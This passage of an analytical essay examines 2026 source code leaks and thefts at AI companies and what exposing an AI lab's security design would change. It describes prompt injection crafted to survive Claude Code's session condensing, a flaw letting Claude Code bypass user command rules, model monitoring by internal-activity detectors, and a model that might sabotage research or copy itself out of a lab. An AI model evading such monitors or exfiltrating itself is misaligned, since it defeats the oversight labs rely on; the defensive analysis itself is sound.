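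AI also makes leaked source code more useful. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find flaws overnight and had a working exploit by morning. Cheng and colleagues expected models of this ability to become widely available within 6 to 12 months of May 2026. As they do, more people will be able to exploit leaked code, but those people will also be increasingly able to work from the binary alone. If models become almost as good with binaries as with source code, leaking the source code of a shipped program will give attackers little extra help.

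### Who gains from a leak

The table covers only what people could learn from the code, and leaves out working passwords and keys.

| Reader | Gain from a shipped program's code | Gain from server code |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals who use other people's exploits | None until someone publishes an exploit | None until someone publishes a method |
| People who can read source code but not binaries | Large, but shrinking as AI improves | Large |
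| Professional exploit developers | Time saved | Large |
| States | Usually small, mostly from code newer than their own copy | Large, unless they have already stolen it |

For shipped programs, the most important group is in the middle of the table: people who can read source code but not binaries. A leak gives them something they couldn't easily have got before. There may be many of them, but the Windows leaks suggest that few had both the skill and the wish to attack anyone. People in this group can also help less skilled criminals by publishing what they find, as the anonymous reader of the Windows code did in 2004.

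Code that runs only on a vendor's servers is different because even a state has no binary to study, and AI doesn't change that. Lawful access to the source is also rarer. Microsoft describes offering governments source code for products that customers can run themselves, such as Windows and Exchange Server. For its cloud services, it mentions technical documentation.

Attackers who want to study server code that hasn't leaked must probe the service from outside or break in and steal the code. Both require contact with the owner's systems, which gives the owner a chance to notice. After a public leak, attackers can study the code on their own computers for as long as they like, and the owner sees nothing until they try an attack. A state can sometimes get server code without a public leak, as Russia did when it stole Azure code, but Russia had to break into Microsoft first, and Microsoft found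 out.

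## Code leaked and stolen from AI companies in 2026

AI companies run most of their secret code on their own servers. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, is a partial exception. The program that reads files and carries out commands runs on the customer's computer, while the model it uses runs on Anthropic's servers. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic published that program's source code by mistake. Later that year, outsiders got into systems at Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic.

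### How the Claude Code source became public

Anthropic wrote Claude Code in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript. Developers usually "minify" such programs before release, using a tool that strips out comments and spacing and shortens names. Errors in minified code are hard to trace, so the tool can also produce a source map, which links each part of the minified program to the original. Bun, the tool Anthropic used, does this by default. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* explains that Anthropic did not exclude the map from version 2.1.88, which it published on npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages.

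Accounts differ slightly on what the map held. InfoQ reports that it pointed to a ZIP archive of the source that anyone could download from Anthropic's cloud storage. According to Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals*, the 59.8 MB map contained the source itself. Both put the leak at about 1,900 files and 512,000 lines.

Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, announced the discovery on X, and within hours people had copied the code to GitHub. Anthropic withdrew the version and sent copyright notices against the copies. But according to The Hacker News, one public copy soon had more than 82,000 forks, which are copies that other GitHub users make in their own accounts. A Canadian student and a collaborator also recreated the program within hours with help from AI agents.

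Anthropic called the leak a packaging mistake "caused by human error, not a security breach". *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an early version of Claude Code had already exposed its source in much the same way in February 2025.

### What readers of the code gained

Anyone who had installed Claude Code already had the minified program, so the leak removed only part of its obscurity.

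| Material | Before the leak | After the leak |
|---|---|---|
| The program's logic | Public, but minified | Public and easy to read |
| Written instructions the program gives the model | Public, as plain text in the program | Public |
| Comments, original names, file structure | Secret, apart from earlier exposures | Public |
| Model weights, training data, customer data | Secret | Secret |

The leak probably helped attackers less than a leak of a compiled program's source code would have, because minified JavaScript is still text in a programming language and is generally easier to study than machine instructions. One commenter quoted by InfoQ thought that anyone who really wanted the code already had it, though that goes a little too far.

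Anthropic said the leak contained no credentials, so it exposed almost entirely design knowledge. Much of this was more useful to competitors than to attackers. Readers learned the code names of unreleased models and found a feature called KAIROS, which would let Claude Code keep working in the background. They also found that Claude Code can add descriptions of nonexistent tools to its requests, to spoil the data for rivals who train models on its output. Like CrowdSec's canaries, this defence works less well once rivals know about it.

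The main security worry was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a file or web page that the model will read. The security company Straiker warned that attackers could now study how Claude Code condenses a long session and write instructions that would survive the condensing. Roy Paz of LayerX Security told Nolan that the code could also reveal how Anthropic's internal systems work, which might help sophisticated attackers get around its safeguards. Users could already discover some of this by watching the requests the program sent from their own computers, but the code would also show what the requests were for.

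### Malware disguised as the leaked code

The first known attacks connected with the leak tricked people into installing malware and did not use the leaked code. Since February, criminals had been putting fake downloads on GitHub under the names of more than 25 software brands. By 1 April, a day after the leak, probably the same group had added a fake copy of the Claude Code source. It appeared near the top of Google's results for searches about the leak. The download installed Vidar, which steals browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and GhostSocks, which lets criminals send their own traffic through the victim's computer.

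Trend Micro found 104 GitHub repositories that had related names and were created within a week of the leak. It confirmed that two distributed malware.

The leak gave these criminals an opportunity, but their attacks aren't evidence that secrecy had been protecting Claude Code's users, because the malware didn't exploit a flaw in the software. A false rumour of a leak would have worked nearly as well. Some victims might have fallen for one of the group's other fake downloads anyway, so even a complete count of infections could overstate the leak's effect.

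Another early alarm, about five npm packages, was probably false. Someone had registered them under names that Anthropic used internally. Anyone trying to build the leaked program might download them, so their owner could have used them to spread malware. The packages were empty, however, and The Hacker News later reported that Anthropic had apparently reserved the names itself to keep attackers from taking them.

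An unrelated attack took place on the same day as the leak. For about three hours on 31 March, npm carried malicious versions of axios, a package that Claude Code depends on. People who installed or updated Claude Code through npm during that time may have given an intruder remote control of their computers.

### A flaw in the permission rules

Within days of the leak, the security company Adversa AI reported a critical flaw that could make Claude Code ignore a user's rules against running certain commands, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak*. Adversa demonstrated the flaw in its own tests, though the Claude model refused some of the obviously malicious commands on its own.

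Adversa very probably used the leaked code, because it quoted a programmer's comment about the faulty check, and minification removes comments. A patient researcher could also have found the flaw in the minified program, which contained the same check. But the comment explained why the programmers had thought their design was safe, which showed a reader what to test. The deleted length check in Windows 2000 had a similarly helpful comment.

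This is fairly good evidence that leaked source code can help someone find a serious flaw in a current product within days. It is weaker evidence of harm, since Adversa published a warning instead of attacking anyone. Researchers had also found flaws in Claude Code before the leak, including some that exposed programmers' computers to attack.

Comparing the number of published flaws before and after March would not isolate the leak's effect. AI was finding more flaws in general that year, and large companies were adopting Claude Code quickly, which gave researchers and attackers more reason to study it. InfoQ also describes the March leak as reportedly the third mistake of this kind, so some attackers may already have had an older copy of the readable source for a year.

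### The thefts from Mistral and OpenAI

In May 2026 the TanStack attack, in which CrowdSec also lost its private code, reached Mistral and OpenAI. TeamPCP offered about 450 Mistral repositories for $25,000 and threatened to publish them free if nobody bought them. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* describes about 5 GB of code for training, fine-tuning, testing and delivering models. When Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* appeared, no public evidence showed that the files were genuine. Mistral did confirm that intruders had compromised its code-management system, according to ForkLog.

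The company's own advisory, Mistral (2026), is more reassuring. It attributes the incident to one developer's device and reports no impact on Mistral's "global infrastructure". Both statements can be true only if Mistral doesn't count its code management system as part of that infrastructure.

The OECD's AI-generated summary, *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach*, adds training data to the list of stolen material. TechRadar instead describes code for training, which is more plausible because 5 GB would hold only a tiny part of the text needed to train a large model. The code for delivering models is probably the most useful to an attacker, especially if it runs only on Mistral's servers. The rest of the stolen material would mainly help a competitor.

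The asking price averaged about $55 a repository. TeamPCP evidently didn't expect the code to sell for much, though a thief who wants to sell quickly may accept less than the code is worth. The stolen files may still have been circulating in September, when similar code was on sale.

Mistral's customers faced a more immediate danger. The worm behind the attack published infected versions of the software kits that customers use to connect to Mistral's models. The npm versions didn't work because they relied on a file that did not exist. The Python version, which was available for roughly three hours, collected credentials from Linux machines that ran it. The worm needed the ability to publish packages in Mistral's name to do this, and reading Mistral's private code would not have been enough.

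The attack compromised two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the intruders got into a small number of the repositories those employees could use and took a limited set of credentials, but no other information or code. The repositories also held the certificates and keys OpenAI uses to sign its apps for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. As a precaution, OpenAI replaced these and every other credential in the repositories.

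OpenAI could limit the danger from its old macOS certificate before cancelling it. By default, macOS blocks apps that have not passed an Apple check called notarization. OpenAI arranged for Apple to refuse to notarize new apps signed with the old certificate, then gave users until 12 June to update. Cancelling the certificate immediately might have blocked genuine OpenAI apps when users first opened them. Nvidia was in a much worse position because Windows still accepted its expired certificates.

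By 13 May OpenAI had found no malware signed with its certificates and no misuse of the stolen credentials. Misuse could still have appeared later, but OpenAI knew which keys to replace. The company had been introducing a setting that makes computers wait before installing newly published packages. The two infected devices didn't have the updated settings yet, and OpenAI said these would have prevented the infection. Even a one-day wait would have kept out Mistral's infected Python package, which was available for only hours.

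### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026 the security company Cathedral reported that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems after running for less than 12 hours. The agents used flaws in other companies' software that Anthropic ran for administration and sales, and Anthropic's own source code seems to have played no part. Neither the software nor the flaws had been publicly identified when *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) described the incident.

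The agents reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including some business contacts and basic account records. It said Cathedral had not reached the company's source code, its model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

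The incident does suggest a limit to secrecy as a defence. An AI company can keep its own code secret, but attackers can still find flaws in the software it buys by studying that software elsewhere. According to Anthropic, Cathedral first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. If so, the 12-hour figure leaves out much of the effort, and the bought software was the easier way in. Cathedral's failure to break into Anthropic's own software is weak evidence about the Claude Code leak, because the leaked code came from a program on customers' computers and not from the systems Cathedral was attacking.

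Alex Stamos, a security specialist who reviewed Cathedral's report for the Washington Post, thought the problem was serious and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. He also said the risk of connecting outside applications to company systems was a huge problem for everyone, according to Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026). An Anthropic employee who resigned in September had already criticised the company for relying on ordinary business software, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

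Both companies had reasons to present the incident in their own favour. Cathedral sells security tools, and one of its founders had taken part in the Pentagon's legal dispute with Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Four former DOGE staffers raised $160 million at a $1.4 billion valuation*. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and breaking the rules of its bug bounty programme. Cathedral said it had accessed as little data as possible.

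Anthropic detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and cut off access the same day. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it had no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws. Anthropic also disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed that they had fixed it. That closed the way in, but Cathedral's staff still know what they read. Anthropic complained that Cathedral had not fully disclosed what it did inside the systems, which makes it harder for Anthropic to work out what Cathedral learned.

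## What exposing an AI lab's security design would change

Intruders have taken code, credentials and internal messages from AI companies, but no lab seems to have publicly lost its security design, the internal account of its defences. The most valuable thing a lab's design protects is usually its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its owner's restrictions. The software leaks are only a partial guide to the effects of exposing a design, because a design differs from source code in important ways.

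### What a security design contains

The general contents of an AI lab's security design are public, though the details are secret. The fullest public guide is RAND's report on securing model weights (2024), which drew on interviews with about 30 specialists. It sets out five security levels, SL1 to SL5. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees, and SL5 is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND thought nobody could yet reach SL5.

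A design that followed this advice would first specify where the weights are stored. At SL3, a lab keeps them in a few centrally managed places, on machines not shared with less secure work. The design would also list who can access them. RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights. Up to 50 could work with them directly on an isolated network, and up to 100 could run their own code on them through a connection that limits how much data comes out.

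*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the first draft of a standard for the top security level, gives a detailed model of the network layout. The lab's sensitive network has no connection to outside networks. It contains "weight enclaves", each in a single building, which run only code that the lab has tested and signed. Most research, including experiments that AI models carry out, takes place elsewhere on the sensitive network.

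The design would also cover monitoring and staff. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company monitors its own models during training and testing. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting worrying activity. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers for staff, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring for people with more access.

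Finally, a lab needs a record of its known gaps. RAND tells labs at SL3 to keep a register of their security risks. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company had added more than 100 controls but was still working to reduce the exceptions to them. An attacker would probably learn more from a list of those exceptions than from a description of the controls.

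Labs publish some of their security design by choice and some because they have to. McKay reports in *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* that OpenAI has outlined how it secures its research supercomputers. California requires frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and Anthropic's covers how it protects weights. METR (2025) notes that the EU's code of practice asks for a "high-level description" of safety measures. A leak would therefore mainly add details, such as which machine does a job, who approves a request and what threshold triggers an alert. For SL4 and above, RAND advises labs to treat such details as sensitive and discuss them only in secure locations.

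### Which parts survive exposure

Kerckhoffs's principle suggests asking whether each part of the security design would still work if an attacker had read about it. How long the lab would need to change that part also matters, and the times below are rough estimates.

| Part of the design | Once an attacker has read it | Time to change |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware-held keys, two-person approval, limits on outgoing data | Should still work | Months or years, but the lab shouldn't need to |
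| Network layout | Still a barrier, but the attacker has less to explore | Months or years |
| Alert thresholds | Lose much of their value | Hours or days |
| Decoys | Lose most of their value | Days |
| Names of key holders | Show the attacker whom to target | Weeks, to move the access to other people |
| Embedded secrets | Work for anyone who has them | Hours |
| List of unfixed weaknesses | Saves the attacker the search | As long as the repairs take |

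If a lab keeps a cryptographic key inside a tamper-resistant chip, someone who reads the design learns which chip holds the key but doesn't get the key. Two-person approval offers similar protection. An Anthropic employee who needs access to model weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission then expires automatically. Someone who learns this procedure still needs the physical key and the second person's approval.

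Limits on outgoing data are the clearest example of a control that doesn't need secrecy. RAND gives the example of a server that can send out at most 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year. Frontier models can take up a terabyte or more, and a terabyte would take about 285 years to copy at that rate. RAND recommends leaving a large safety margin by assuming that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the whole. Copying a tenth of a terabyte would still take about 29 years, and knowing the limit wouldn't help a thief do it faster. This assumes that the lab has built the control as designed, which is why the record of exceptions is so sensitive.

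Decoys depend on secrecy. A lab might leave a fake copy of its weights on a server that no employee has reason to open, so that any access sets off an alarm. This doesn't work on someone who knows the copy is fake. The loss may be small, however, since RAND reports that many experts think decoys are ineffective.

Alert thresholds are more valuable, because a reader can learn from them what the lab regards as normal. OpenAI's 30-minute target reveals much less, since it sets how quickly staff should hear of a problem but doesn't define what counts as one. RAND advises labs at SL4 to run several monitoring systems that most employees can't see or read about. That fits Swire's view that surveillance is worth keeping secret.

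The names of key holders deserve more protection than the approval procedure. At LastPass, an intruder reached customers' data through a key holder's home computer. RAND points out that a spy who recruits an employee can pretend to work for anyone and can tailor the story to what the employee already believes, so loyalty to the lab is less of a safeguard than it seems.

A security design doesn't need to contain embedded secrets or lists of unfixed weaknesses. Engineers include them because it's convenient to put a working password in a set of instructions, or to note beside a control that it doesn't yet cover every machine.

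### How far the software cases apply

A lab never ships its security design, so outsiders have no binary to study. The nearest precedents are therefore the leaks of server code at Twitch and CrowdSec. Neither leak led to a known attack that used knowledge of the design, but these are only two cases.

A flaw in Windows works against millions of computers, whereas a lab's security design describes one organisation. Criminals who attack in bulk would have little use for the design, but a group that already wants to steal from that lab would find almost every page relevant, and might need to succeed only once. After the first attacks on a software product, its maker can issue a patch to protect everyone who hasn't been attacked, but a lab can't get stolen model weights back. The small number of known attacks after software leaks is therefore less reassuring for a lab than for a software company.

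Patching also differs, partly in the lab's favour. A lab runs its own systems, so it doesn't have to wait for customers to install a repair, as Microsoft had to before WannaCry. But this helps only with things the lab can change quickly.

OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 suggests that much of a lab's security design is slow to change. After a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI began rebuilding the environments in which it trains and tests models. It isolated risky work more strictly, removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut the number of accounts with permanent privileges. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened and tested its defences. On 18 August a significant number of research tasks were still waiting to move to the new environments, and OpenAI said the work had caused great cost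 and delay. Secure buildings and the security features of AI chips take far longer to change, and Thiergart and colleagues say labs need to plan them years ahead.

The case for applying the software record to AI labs is that a lab can keep the kinds of things that did the damage out of its security design. Criminals used Nvidia's signing keys, the LastPass intruder used stolen credentials, and WannaCry used a finished exploit. At F5, the list of unfixed flaws is a more likely cause of the attacks than the code, if the theft led to them at all. Without such material, the design would mostly describe how things work, and that knowledge has done little known harm by itself.

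RAND's testing advice also assumes that attackers may have the design. At SL3, a lab gives a skilled outside team its design, its code and an employee's credentials, and pays the team to attack. The lab should also have two independent layers of defence, and should count the test as failed if the team defeats even one of them. Passing such a test gives a lab direct evidence about exposure, which is better than any analogy with Windows, but how good that evidence is depends on the testers' skill. Some of RAND's experts thought that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

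Past source code leaks therefore seem a good guide to what a lab should protect first, but not to how much a leaked security design would raise the chance of a break-in. This is especially true of network layout and monitoring, for which there is hardly any comparable case. The exception is knowledge about people, since Lapsus$ used what it learned about companies' staff and help desks to get more access, and the same method could work against a lab.

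### Who gains most: an example with invented figures

Without an estimate of that chance, one can still work out which attackers would matter most under different assumptions. Every probability in this example is invented. Suppose the yearly chance of a successful break-in, by type of attacker, is as follows:

| Attackers | Before exposure | After exposure | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-tier | 20% | 21% | 1 percentage point |
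| Weaker | 2% | 5% | 3 percentage points |

If a break-in by either group causes the same loss, L, the extra loss to expect each year is

(0.21 − 0.20) × L + (0.05 − 0.02) × L = 0.01L + 0.03L = 0.04L

The weaker group accounts for 0.03L of this, or three quarters of the added risk. Top-tier attackers are still much more likely to get in, and they account for 81% of the expected loss after the exposure, down from 91% before it. A lab with these figures should still build its defences mainly against top-tier attackers, but its response to the leak should focus on whatever made break-ins easier for the weaker group.

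The formula counts two break-ins in the same year as two full losses. If a second theft of the same weights did no further harm, and the two groups' chances were independent, the chance of at least one break-in would rise from 21.6% to about 25%. The weaker group would then account for about 71% of the increase, so counting both losses in full makes little difference.

The assumption about how much top-tier attackers learn makes much more difference. The example gives them a small increase because they can explore a network once they are inside. But nobody outside the lab has seen the design, so they might learn a lot from it. If exposure raised their chance of success from 20% to 25%, instead of to 21%, their increase would be five points and the weaker group's would still be three, so the weaker group's share of the total increase would fall to 37.5%. RAND's experts disagreed more about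 what the strongest attackers can do than about what weaker ones can, so the top row of the table is harder to fill in with real figures. The weaker group's figures, in the bottom row, may change quickly. IFP, a US think tank, expects AI to make less well-funded attackers increasingly capable, which could help them use a leaked design or manage without one.

Now suppose that only top-tier attackers could use what they stole. A break-in by the weaker group would then cause no loss. The added risk would fall from 0.04L to 0.01L, and all of it would come from the top tier. In between, let u be the loss from a weaker group's theft as a fraction of the loss from a top-tier one. With the original probabilities, the weaker group's share of the added risk is 3u / (1 + 3u):

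| u | Weaker group's share | Total added risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal losses) | 75% | 0.04L |
| 1/3 | 50% | 0.02L |
| 1/10 | 23% | 0.013L |
| 0 (only top-tier attackers can use it) | 0% | 0.01L |

For model weights, u is probably well above zero. RAND thought a thief would need only computing power and knowledge of the model's structure to use them, and might be able to work out the structure from the weights. It also thought that running a model cost little. A thief who couldn't run the model could still sell it, as gangs tried to do with the code they took from GitHub and Mistral. If a state bought it, the loss would be about the same as if the state had stolen it. Research code might be closer to the bottom of the table, because few groups could afford to train a large model with it, but a thief could sell that too.

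### What a lab could do beforehand

A lab can remove the most dangerous material from its security design before anyone steals it. Working keys belong in hardware or a key management system, and unfixed weaknesses in a separate database that few people can read. The lab could put alert thresholds, the locations of decoys and the names of key holders in separate restricted documents. Thiergart and colleagues similarly leave the techniques and thresholds for monitoring staff to a separate document. Someone who broke into one document store would then get the general design but not the parts that depend on secrecy, unless the same login opened everything.

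The lab can then give the general design to outside testers and see what they can do with it. If a control fails because the testers have read about it, the lab should strengthen the control or, if that isn't possible, move the revealing detail to a restricted document. The lab can also use the test results to decide what to publish. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on redacting risk reports and having outsiders review them.

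A lab can easily replace thresholds and decoys if it has prepared new ones and practised the change. Other parts of the design take years to rebuild, so the lab needs further defences that will hold in the meantime. RAND recommends two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. Thiergart's task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to, which is possible only if they have started on the buildings and hardware long before.

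Key holders are safer if stealing one person's login isn't enough to gain access. Temporary access, a second approver and rotating approvers all help. NIST suggests the rotation as a protection against collusion. The design can refer to these people by role instead of by name. At SL5, RAND recommends personal protection for people who handle sensitive material.

The fewer unfixed weaknesses a lab has, the less a thief gains from stealing a list of them. In 2025 Anthropic said it was trying to shorten the time it takes to discover risks after they appear and then treat them. A lab can't realistically fix everything at once, so it could start with the weaknesses that would be easiest to exploit after reading about them.

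The lab should also decide which AI models may read the design. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, and models doing that work will need some information about the defences. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that might sabotage research or copy itself out of the lab as a kind of insider threat. Like a human contractor, a model that checks one part of the network doesn't need the whole design.

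Finally, the lab can log every time a person or a model opens part of the design, and keep the log where an intruder can't alter it. After a theft, the log would show which thresholds, decoys and approvers to change first. Without it, the lab would have to assume the thief had read everything.
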